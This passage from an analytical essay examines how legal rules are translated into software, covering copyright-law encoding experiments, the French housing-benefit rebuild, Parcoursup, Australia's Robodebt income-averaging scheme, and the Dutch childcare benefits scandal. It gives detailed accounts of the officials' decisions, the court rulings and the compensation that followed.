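The measure also does not show whether coders agree on what the law means. Two coders can write different rules that always give the same answer. For example, one section grants a right over literary works "other than a computer program". One coder put the exclusion inside a single rule, while another wrote three rules, including a general one and an exception that overrides it. Both encodings are valid, but the measure counts them as different. Three coders who all misread a section in the same way, however, would score 100%. Running the programs on the same invented cases, as with Ana's calendar, would have tested agreement more directly. The team did only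 preliminary testing of this kind, against a few court decisions.

Some of the remaining differences could matter in law. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when judging whether a use for research or study is fair. The word "shall" makes considering them compulsory. The coding language had a marker for obligations, but one of the three coders entered the matters as ordinary statements. A program built on that version might not warn an official who skipped one of them.

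The coders also disagreed on the phrase "research or study". One treated it as a single atom and another separated the two purposes. Huggins and colleagues prefer the second approach because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The practical effect is unclear. The exception applies if either purpose is present, so both versions give the same result as long as the person answering considers each purpose. But someone faced with one combined question might think only about research.

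Unlike the programmers in the American study, these coders often recognised vague terms. For a phrase such as "sufficient acknowledgement", they could mark the atom with an asterisk and add a note that a person had to interpret it, sometimes with a reference to case law. The asterisk made it visible that someone had to make a choice, though it did not identify who.

The same group later encoded the ePayments Code, a voluntary Australian code of conduct for electronic payments. Huggins and colleagues found that their version worked mainly for its intended purpose, informing consumers, and that other uses would require emphasising different features. An agency that reuses somebody else's encoding may therefore have to reconsider choices that were reasonable for the original users.

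### Rebuilding a benefit that millions receive

Most encoding experiments create new programs for law that no agency has automated. Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that few have tried to replicate a system already in use. He took part in one that tried to replicate the system for French housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year.

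The family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates these payments with a system called CRISTAL, which dates from about 1997, and a newer component in a proprietary Oracle language. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, wanted to compare the code with the law. They found the published CRISTAL code unreadable, and the agency had not published the Oracle component, so they decided to rewrite the calculation from the legal texts.

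They translated 106 pages of statutes and regulations into about 7,000 lines of code in Catala, a language that places code beside the legal text. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing it together, or roughly half an hour per page. Legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The total was one and a half to two months of one person's work, which is little for a benefit of this size, but it covered only the calculation, not the rest of a working system.

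To write the program again, the team had to ask what information each rule required. They found that some of the agency's programming choices had affected its forms. Applicants had to give a date of conception, which is medical information, probably because that date made the calculation easier. The forms also simplified family situations in a way that could confuse people. In one borderline case between two types of housing benefit, the result favoured the claimant, possibly without anyone noticing.

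*Rules, Computation and Politics*, the paper from the same project, calls such choices unnoticed micro-choices and sorts them into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization", meaning that a choice disappears from view. The researchers could not read the working code, so they inferred what its developers had done, and some of their explanations are guesses. The developers may have discussed the date of conception at length and had a good reason to ask for it, but an outsider has no way to find out, and the applicant has to supply the date either way.

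The published law contained mistakes too. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of parameters that the calculation needed was missing. A programmer who copied the text would have encoded the wrong amount, but quietly correcting it would have meant changing a legal text without authority. After the mistakes were reported, an order of 29 July 2022 corrected them. Merigoux and colleagues regard such errors as a normal part of writing complicated rules.

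They also interviewed ten officials from the ministries that write the rules and supervise the agency. At the housing ministry, public works engineers, not lawyers, draft the regulations on how to calculate the benefit. If the agency reports that it cannot implement a regulation, the ministry rewrites it. The supervising ministries have no access to the agency's source code and lack the expertise to inspect or rebuild it. The ministries set the agency targets for improving its systems, but the agency itself chooses them.

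The ministries are formally responsible for the French calculation. They have the authority to write the regulations and the duty to supervise the agency that applies them, but they cannot see which interpretations of the rules the agency has encoded. Citron describes the same difficulty for American agency heads, except that in France the gap is between two parts of the same government.

### How far these results apply

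Escher and colleagues compare their teams to non-profit projects and to hackathons, where small groups build a legal tool in a few hours, and they warn against extending the results to well-funded commercial development. A benefits agency usually has months, a testing team and policy staff who know the rules. They would probably notice if a tool ignored student loans whenever the user owed child support, because a test case with both debts would reveal the error.

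More time might help less with the strict readings. The law students chose the poverty line because they believed software needed it, and nothing suggests they were short of time. Experienced policy staff who share that belief could make the same choice, and even careful testing against their specification would not reveal that it is harsher than the law.

The Copyright Act experiment had only three participants, and they did not encode any case law. The French study had one lawyer and programmer pair, so it cannot show how much a second pair would have differed. A related project suggests that a second pair might have differed. In *Catala* (2021), the language's developers encoded French family benefits from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and found a discrepancy with the version in OpenFisca, an open platform for tax and benefit rules. Other researchers have since reused the pair's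 housing benefit program, for example as a benchmark for automated testing in *CUTECat* (2024). Reuse can reveal faults in the program, but a replication would need a new pair to start from the same 106 pages without seeing the first pair's code.

Professionals do sometimes notice these choices and refer them to others. *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique* (Réveillère, 2023) includes an account by the computer scientist Claire Mathieu, who helped build Parcoursup, the platform that has handled French university admissions since 2018. The law required a minimum percentage of scholarship holders on each course, and Mathieu's group saw that this could mean a percentage of the offers a course makes or of the places it fills. Suppose a course makes 100 offers, five of them to scholarship holders, and 60 students accept, including two of the five. The course meets a 5% minimum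 if the percentage is based on offers, but not if it is based on places, where scholarship holders make up only 3.3%. After taking advice from lawyers, the group chose offers, reasoning that the law guaranteed students an opportunity, not a particular result for the course.

A second rule capped the share of candidates from outside the local education district. The two rules could conflict. For instance, a course might have to admit at least 10% scholarship holders and at most 5% outsiders when all the scholarship holders came from outside the district. This time the group declined to choose between the rules, because its job was to implement the law, not make it. It asked the lawmakers, who said the scholarship minimum should take priority.

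## Robodebt: yearly income treated as fortnightly income

In 2014, Australian officials planning a new debt-recovery system asked the department responsible for the law about their method. Its lawyers doubted that the method was legal, but the officials used it anyway, unlike Mathieu's group, which followed the lawmakers' answer to its question. The system, later known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received social security benefits.

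A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a longer summary by the Attorney-General's Department. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and collected the debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation.

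### How the system calculated a debt

The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. The tax office had only the total that each employer reported, with a period of employment that could be as vague as the whole financial year. Human Services used that total in five steps:

1. The system compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared while on benefits.
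2. If the two differed, it sent the person a letter telling them to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period.
4. Wherever this average was higher than a person on benefits could earn without losing money, the system treated part of the benefit as an overpayment. It added up the overpayments and raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.
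5. Human Services then took the money from current benefits, arranged repayments, sent in debt collectors or seized tax refunds.

In a simplified, invented example, someone claims a benefit for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. The first A$150 earned in a fortnight (the "free area") does not affect the benefit, and each dollar above it reduces the benefit by 60 cents (the "taper"). The employer reports the total of A$26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment.

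| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (on benefit) | Last 13 fortnights (in work) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | $0 | No benefit to reduce |
| Reduction the system calculates | ($1,000 − $150) × 60% = $510 | No benefit to reduce |

The system alleges a debt of $510 × 13 = $6,630, or $7,293 with the penalty. The true debt is zero.

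The result depends heavily on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported that the job covered only the second half of the year, the system would have put $2,000 into each of those 13 fortnights and found no debt. The claimant had no control over those dates and might never have seen them.

Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Suppose someone stays on the benefit all year, earns $300 every other fortnight and declares none of it. The benefit should have been $90 lower in each of 13 fortnights, so the person owes $1,170. But $3,900 spread over 26 fortnights is $150 a fortnight, which is within the free area, so the system finds no overpayment. The Act requires the person's actual income in each fortnight, and dividing a yearly total cannot recover it.

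### Averaging, the burden of proof and human checks

Human Services had compared tax and benefit data for years before Robodebt, using the differences to pick about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Robodebt changed what counted as proof, who had to provide it and whether an official looked at the case. The department could have made any one of these changes without the others.

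The Act allows averaging in some specified circumstances, and officials had occasionally used it when the person agreed that their income had been steady. In a June 2014 minute, the compliance branch of Human Services claimed that one of the provisions allowing this, section 1068-G8, removed any legal obstacle to averaging tax data. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding of the section. Two officials behind the proposal, neither a lawyer, told the Commission they had seen no conflict with the fortnightly test, because dividing a yearly total produced a fortnightly figure.

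Averaging was especially inaccurate for the people it was most likely to be used on. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumes stable earnings all year. Many claimants do not work standard full-time hours, and students' work follows the academic year, which does not match the tax year. In 2014, Human Services itself found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand.

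The system used the average when people did not provide evidence of their actual earnings. This happened often because the department had shifted the burden of proof to them. They had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. In trials in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond.

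Replying could also lead to a debt. The letter showed a yearly total and asked whether it was right, and someone who had earned that amount would naturally confirm it. Nobody warned them that the system would spread the money evenly across fortnights, including those when they had not worked. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, by 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

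Officials said they used averaging only as a "last resort", when a person had declined the chance to give better information, but it settled three-quarters of cases. An agency does need some rule for non-responders, or people could keep overpayments by never replying. But Human Services could lawfully have asked employers for pay records, as its staff had done before. Officials also described the average as the "best available evidence". The Royal Commission replied that the best evidence available must still be capable of supporting the decision.

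Savings depended on removing staff from the process. Employees who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so people would have to go online. After the full launch in September 2016, the system sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as staff had previously reviewed in a year. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). Its report also described the automation as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

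Human checks alone would not have made the scheme lawful. In July 2015, more than a year before the full online launch, the department began a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when a person did not respond. In 2017 it added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but the debts were still unlawful because the person doing that step followed the same rule about what counted as proof. In the following years, about 52% to 66% of the scheme's debt calculations still used averaging.

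Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained to her managers in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

### What officials knew before the launch

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt based on averaging a year's income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Policy staff there gave similar advice. In January 2015, Social Services told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. Human Services' next draft omitted both averaging and the need for new legislation. The summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet identifies Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services,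 as the person who changed the wording.

On 20 February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed a briefing that kept part of the warning by mentioning the need for legislative change. Less than two weeks later, a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. The version that a Cabinet committee considered on 25 March did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

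The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. It found that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal advice had reversed. It did not blame Marise Payne, then human services minister, for relying on the proposal's assurance. Australia's anti-corruption commission later examined some of the same events and cleared Campbell and Morrison of corrupt conduct.

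A law allowing income averaging would have had to change the basis on which people had already received their benefits, because the system was going to look back several years. The Royal Commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

### How the scheme lasted until late 2019

By December 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with obviously wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister explaining how averaging caused these errors. Much of the public argument was about a "20% error rate", a figure based on the roughly one in five letters sent in the second half of 2016 that had ended without a debt. The figure was misleading because it counted the other 80% as correct, even though many of those debts came from averaging.

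The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services now had a second legal opinion, which accepted averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case in support. The department gave the Ombudsman this opinion but at first withheld the 2014 advice. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had made that decision.

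The Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice and got it. Social Services explained the contradiction by saying that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data, but that opportunity had always been part of the plan. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the system's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements", and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. While the Ombudsman was preparing a follow-up report in 2019, the new head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section on legality.

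The Administrative Appeals Tribunal should have been harder to ignore, because it could overturn individual debts. On 8 March 2017, one of its members ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. Human Services did not appeal. In this and similar cases, the department followed the tribunal's orders for the person concerned but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other claimants could not easily use them. The debt notices also did not explain the calculation, so few people could bring a strong appeal.

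Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published a legal critique in April 2018. His article and another tribunal decision led Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In draft advice in August 2018, the firm said that the Act did not permit averaging of this kind. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

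Robodebt ended because two women sued in the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, which let the department avoid a ruling. But government lawyers working on her case saw no legal basis for the debt and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September 2019 he advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady income over matching periods.

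The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The government closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

### Reconciling the figures

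Published totals for Robodebt vary because they count different things. The figure of 866,857 in the original proposal is the number of possible overpayments to investigate, not the number of people with debts. The most recent official count of debts, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), closely matches the Royal Commission's.

| | Federal Court, 2026 | Royal Commission, 2023 |
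| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlawful debts | At least $1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people | $1.751 billion written off |
| Money collected | About $751 million, from about 381,000 people | $746 million refunded, to about 381,000 people |

On the court's figures, the average unlawful debt was about $4,070. Roughly 52,000 people with such a debt had paid nothing towards it. The refunds returned money paid towards debts already included in the $1.75 billion, so adding the two figures would count that money twice.

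The Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to "more than 500,000 victims". That figure may include people who had to respond to a letter but never had a debt based on averaged income.

Reports of the cost can also mislead. SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* describes a payout of more than $1.8 billion in 2020, but the government did not pay that much in cash. The figure fits if SBS added the $1.763 billion in debts to the $112 million in compensation that the government agreed to pay that year. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, roughly the total with the 2026 settlement added. The refunds and the two settlements come to about $1.4 billion in cash, more than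 half of which was money the government had unlawfully collected.

There is no count of the people who died. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

### Compensation and misconduct findings

People with averaged debts began a class action on 19 November 2019, the day the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The government settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement's $112 million in compensation went to people who had lost money.

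The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. Two members of the class action applied to reopen the settlement. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement, which Justice Beach approved on 23 June 2026. He called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and thought the misfeasance claim was especially strong for the period after early 2017. Because the case settled, no court decided whether any official had committed the tort.

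The new settlement provides $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. After a $35 million commission for the company that financed the litigation and some small payments, about $440 million remains. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average would be around $3,500 if everyone qualified and the whole sum was paid out. Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment:

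- People from whom the government took money they did not owe can receive $1,750 without further proof.
- Others with an averaged debt can receive $1,000 if they show that it caused them a loss.
- An individual assessment can award more, including up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness.
- Close relatives can claim for a psychiatric illness of their own if a Robodebt contributed to a death.

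The settlement pays nothing to people who replied to the letter with their own income records and whose debts the department then calculated from those records. Justice Beach considered this fair because they never had an unlawful averaged debt. But they did have to search for years-old payslips. In effect, the settlement compensates people for the department's use of averaging as proof, but not for its shifting the burden of proof onto them. According to the notice *New robodebt class action settlement*, as of 21 October 2026, Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, expected to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and begin individual payments in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the government stopped averaging.

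The misconduct inquiries took almost as long. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them. In October 2024, the NACC's inspector found that apprehended bias had affected this decision (ACOSS, 2024). The investigation began in April 2025.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services while preparing the Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence and criminal courts could not use key admissions made during the investigation. ACOSS (2026) said the findings would be devastating for the people Robodebt had harmed.

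In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison, the former prime minister, says the investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* reports that the commission blamed the departments for his not realising that their advice was misleading. The two inquiries disagree about how much he could reasonably have noticed. They also applied different standards, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. The government has declared all the investigations complete. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* covers the release of the sealed chapter.

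### Was Robodebt a translation failure?

There is a good case that it was not. The Act referred to actual fortnightly income, so officials had only one acceptable reading on that point. Lawyers at the department responsible for the Act told them so before the system existed. The averaging part of the program apparently did what its designers wanted. In the terms used for Ana's benefit, officials made a policy decision that only parliament could make, and then hid it from Cabinet.

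Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, also blames people rather than the machine. She compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee. The comparison seems wrong to me in one respect, because the computer could easily divide a yearly total by 26, and even a highly qualified employee could not have worked out fortnightly income from the yearly total alone.

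The translation did go wrong at the start. The June 2014 minute misread section 1068-G8, and the officials who wrote it worked in a compliance branch with no authority to interpret the Act for the government. This early error was much like those in the bankruptcy tools that Escher and colleagues studied, in which people without legal training misread a statute and built the mistake into software. But Human Services had received the correct reading by January 2015, so an honest mistake doesn't explain what it did after that.

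The Ombudsman's report shows that a check on the translation can also fail. He examined the business rules and concluded that they reflected the legislation, but he relied heavily on the departments' assurances about what the legislation allowed. Applying both the rules and the Act's fortnightly test to a claimant who had worked for half the year would have exposed the problem.

Robodebt also suggests that naming an owner is not enough. The averaging rule had an obvious owner. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary, the Royal Commission's report treated Social Services as the "owner of the legislation". Social Services objected in 2014 and early 2015, then lost track of the issue or chose not to pursue it, and by 2017 was defending the scheme. It had the authority to interpret the Act but did not control the software, and its minister wanted the savings.

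An internal register of interpretive choices might not have helped, since the officials who took averaging out of the Cabinet papers could have left it out of the register too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. If they had been available in 2015, outsiders could have compared the averaging rule with the Act before the first large batch of letters. But the press and ACOSS had worked out how the system worked by the end of 2016, and the system still ran for almost three more years. The government stopped only after claimants sued and the Solicitor-General advised it that the debts had no legal basis.

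## The Dutch childcare benefits case: full repayment for partial proof

Robodebt ended after two women took the Australian government to court. Dutch parents also sued when their tax authority demanded back their childcare benefit, but from 2011 until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule behind those demands. The Dutch statutes were less clear than the Australian Act, which plainly meant actual fortnightly income. They left open how much a parent should repay if she had paid for childcare but could not prove every euro. Officials decided this in 2009, but the government's account does not make clear which officials.

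### A benefit paid in advance

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005, and by 2020 about 583,000 households received it, according to the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The state pays part of the cost of childcare, with a larger share for parents on low incomes. Parents must pay the rest, which Dutch officials call the personal contribution.

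The most detailed account of what went wrong is the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions for the benefit and decided how to calculate it. The Benefits department of the tax authority, under the Ministry of Finance, paid the money and recovered it.

Parents estimated their costs for the coming year, and the department paid an advance based on that estimate, so some repayments were unavoidable. A parent who misjudged her childcare by half an hour a day could owe €1,200 by the end of the year. But until 2011 the department's computer system was too weak to check claims before paying them, and some checks came five years late. By then a parent who had misunderstood the rules could have repeated the mistake every year.

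### What a missing €200 could cost

Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year. She receives €10,000 in benefit and has to pay the other €2,000 herself. When the department checks her claim, she can prove she paid €1,800 of her share, so she has accounted for €11,800 of the €12,000, or 98.3%.

| How to treat the missing €200 | She repays |
| --- | --- |
| She has not proved the full cost, so she had no right to any benefit | €10,000 |
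| She proved 98.3% of the cost, so she keeps 98.3% of the benefit | €167 |
| She repays only the part of her contribution that she cannot prove | €200 |
| She proved 90% of her own share, so she keeps 90% of the benefit | €1,000 |

The department applied the first reading, which became known as "all or nothing". The others had support too. The cabinet adopted the second in December 2019, a junior finance minister had preferred the third in 2012, and Bert Marseille, a professor of administrative law, used the fourth as an example in his testimony to the inquiry. A programmer told to be "proportionate" would still have had to choose between three amounts, the largest six times the smallest. All four readings also treat the unproven €200 as unpaid, though the parent may have paid it and lost the bank statement.

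In 2018 the court ruled that a parent had no right to the benefit because €190 of a €17,062 childcare bill was unpaid. The department applied the same rule to paperwork, so a family could lose a full year's benefit over a missing signature. In a 2011 case, the contract with a childminder omitted the hourly price, number of hours and duration, and the court agreed that the parent was entitled to nothing.

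The department also decided how fast people had to repay. Normally it would set monthly instalments that a family could afford and stop collecting after two years. If it suspected "malice or gross negligence", it instead demanded the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be €417 each for the parent in the example. It could seize the cars of people who fell behind or force them to sell their homes. Between 2012 and 2019 it applied the "malice or gross negligence" label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. When the government later checked a sample, it found 94% of the labels in it unjustified by the standards of 2020, because officials had not recorded a proper reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parent the grounds.

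### What the statutes required

The department first worked out how much benefit the parent was entitled to, and then recovered whatever it had paid above that amount. The Childcare Act governed the first step and made the benefit depend on the parents' ability to pay and the costs of childcare. The second step was governed by section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, under which the person "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery", in the translation used in the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021).

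Section 26 sounds severe, but it does not produce a bill for €10,000 on its own. If the first step gives the parent €9,833, the amount to recover is €167, and section 26 obliges her to pay all €167. She owes €10,000 only if somebody has already decided that incomplete proof means no entitlement. In invented code, the two readings of the first step might look like this:

`entitlement = 10000 if proved_costs >= 12000 else 0`

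`entitlement = 10000 * proved_costs / 12000`

The line that calculates the repayment would be the same in both programs. An auditor who compared either program with section 26 would find nothing wrong.

Marseille similarly found section 26 strict, but saw nothing in the rules on the amount of the benefit that ruled out a proportionate award. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry committee found no sign in the bill or its passage through parliament that legislators had wanted an all-or-nothing rule. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise European governments, also concluded that the authorities had chosen this interpretation. It added that the rigid legislation, which gave officials little discretion, was arguably the root of the problem.

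Parliament could have let the department depart from the rules in extreme cases. In 2004 the advisory division of the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, recommended a hardship clause for this purpose. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department had to work like a machine because it would handle so many payments. The council that represents the Dutch courts had warned that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. Parliament enacted a clause that covered only the assets test and did not widen it until 2020.

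### The choice in 2009

In 2009 the department was investigating childminding agencies that offered "free" childcare, for which parents contributed little or nothing. It asked the State Advocate, the government's legal adviser, whether it could set those parents' benefit at zero. He advised setting a lower amount and assessing each case individually, and he thought proportionate awards were possible. He also called the strict reading "arguable".

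The department chose the strict reading because it regarded these parents as fraudsters. It sought the courts' approval rather than putting the decision to ministers. It then applied the same reading to parents who had only made administrative errors and whom nobody had reason to suspect of fraud.

This is a clearer example of an interpretive choice than Robodebt's averaging rule, because the government's lawyer considered both readings defensible. Responsibility for the choice was also unclear, because the Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for the method of calculation but officials in another ministry made the decision.

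### How the judges closed the question

The Council of State also has a judicial division, which hears the final appeal in benefit cases. The inquiry committee asked a law professor, S.E. Zijlstra, to trace the division's rulings. In August 2011, in a case about housing benefit, the judges held that the General Act contained no provision for waiving or reducing a repayment. Their judgment records no argument from the department on this, so they may have reached that view without its help. They later applied the same view to childcare benefit.

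Under a general rule of Dutch administrative law, a decision's harm to a citizen must not be disproportionate to its purpose, but the rule applies only where a statute leaves officials room to weigh interests. The judges thought the benefit laws left no such room, so they never considered whether a missing €200 could justify a bill for €10,000. Parents who relied on the European Convention on Human Rights also lost, because the judges held that an advance payment was not a possession and so taking it back did not deprive anyone of property.

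The department gave its fullest statement of the rule in June 2016, when it told the court that the law did not allow it to take partial payment into account. It also argued that a threshold of, say, 95% would be arbitrary and would encourage parents to exploit it. Yet in September 2014 its own Benefits management team had decided that staff could make proportionate awards in relevant cases, and in February 2015 the team decided to continue. The inquiry committee could not establish what happened to those decisions.

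The department's best argument for strictness, which it made to the court in 2019, was that parents might overstate their costs and gamble on escaping a check if they stood to lose only the excess. That is a weakness of proportionate awards, but the law already allowed fines of up to 100% of the money involved in a fraud, which could deter such parents without ruining someone who had lost a receipt.

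The court began to relax the rule in April 2019, when it decided that a gap of €115.44 in a bill of €11,891 was too small to cost a parent the whole benefit. The gap was 0.97% of the bill, compared with 1.1% in the €190 case. On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the rule in the case of a family facing a demand for €34,566. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions, but the court now held that the department could base the benefit on the costs a parent had paid, and that section 26 did not compel it to recover the full amount.

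The judges said they made the change because of the serious financial consequences they had seen in many cases, and they cited reports on families in debt. Marseille approved of the result but criticised the explanation, saying the judges should have admitted that they had been misreading the Childcare Act all along.

### Ministers who doubted the rule

Several ministers had noticed how harsh the rule was. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted to collect only the unpaid contributions from parents who had used one of the "free" agencies. He approved a detailed plan on 17 December. Two days later the Council of State upheld full recovery in another case. By February his officials were advising him that full recovery was his only legal option, and he gave way.

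Experts still disagree about whether he had one. Marseille was convinced that the judges would have accepted a more lenient policy if the department had defended it as its own reading of the law. Zijlstra thought that unlikely. Michiel Scheltema, formerly the government's commissioner for administrative law, argued that the department should have reconsidered before the judges did, because it could see the consequences better. Events in 2019 give Scheltema some support. On 9 October, two weeks before the court's reversal, ministers decided to prepare proportionate awards, although the April ruling had already loosened the rule.

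Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, wrote on a memo in November 2014 that he wondered "why the whole amount must be repaid". He agreed to telephone Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, if Asscher's officials refused to change the law. They refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes and he never called. That July, Asscher was informed in a document that the issue was no longer a priority for Wiebes. The inquiry committee could not find out where that claim came from, and the head of the tax authority at the time could not explain it.

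Asscher testified that his officials had never offered him a proportionate scheme. Parents had written to him about repayment demands of between €8,000 and more than €30,000, but he understood that the highest court had settled the matter. His ministry was also designing a new funding system, which the government dropped in 2018. Finance officials thought they needed a change in the law, but the ministry responsible for that law did not want one.

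### The model that chose whom to check

The all-or-nothing rule determined what happened to a parent after a check found a gap. The department used a separate system, a *risk-classification model*, to help decide whom to check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious ones. Staff then examined those by hand and could ask for more documents.

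One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to Amnesty International research reported by DutchNews.nl (2021). In July 2020 the data protection regulator concluded that this use of nationality had been discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner", according to the Associated Press' *Dutch watchdog* (2020).

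The regulator also objected to how the department stored and used nationality data outside the model. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that in 2018 the department still held nationality data on 1.4 million Dutch citizens that it should have deleted in 2014. The department had also used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud. In the *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a formal decision addressed to the finance minister, the regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million.

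The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed every application for the benefit in 2014 and 2018. It found that the authority was on average up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks and other supervision, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure does not isolate the effect of the citizenship indicator, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. Outsiders could not have worked out the effect at the time. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that parents, journalists and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the model, or even about its existence.

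The legal rule may also have affected what the model learned. If the department counted an application as incorrect whenever proof for €200 was missing, the model would have learned to flag parents who struggle with paperwork as well as parents who cheat.

The two problems called for different remedies. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 parents, of whom 200 cannot prove €200 of their costs. If the model selects 10% of the first group and 5% of the second, staff will find about 20 of these parents in the first and 10 in the second. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each of them repays €10,000, so the groups repay €200,000 and €100,000. Under the proportionate rule, the totals are about €3,300 and €1,700. Correcting only the model would select both groups at the same rate but leave the €10,000 bills unchanged. If only the rule were corrected, the bills would be about sixty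 times smaller, but the first group would still repay twice as much as the second.

### What software contributed

The risk model discriminated in selecting people for checks, and those people then faced a ruinous repayment rule. The weak system in use before 2011 delayed checks and let debts build up, and its replacement allowed many more checks. Software restrictions helped parents in one respect, by limiting compulsory recovery to at most eight years.

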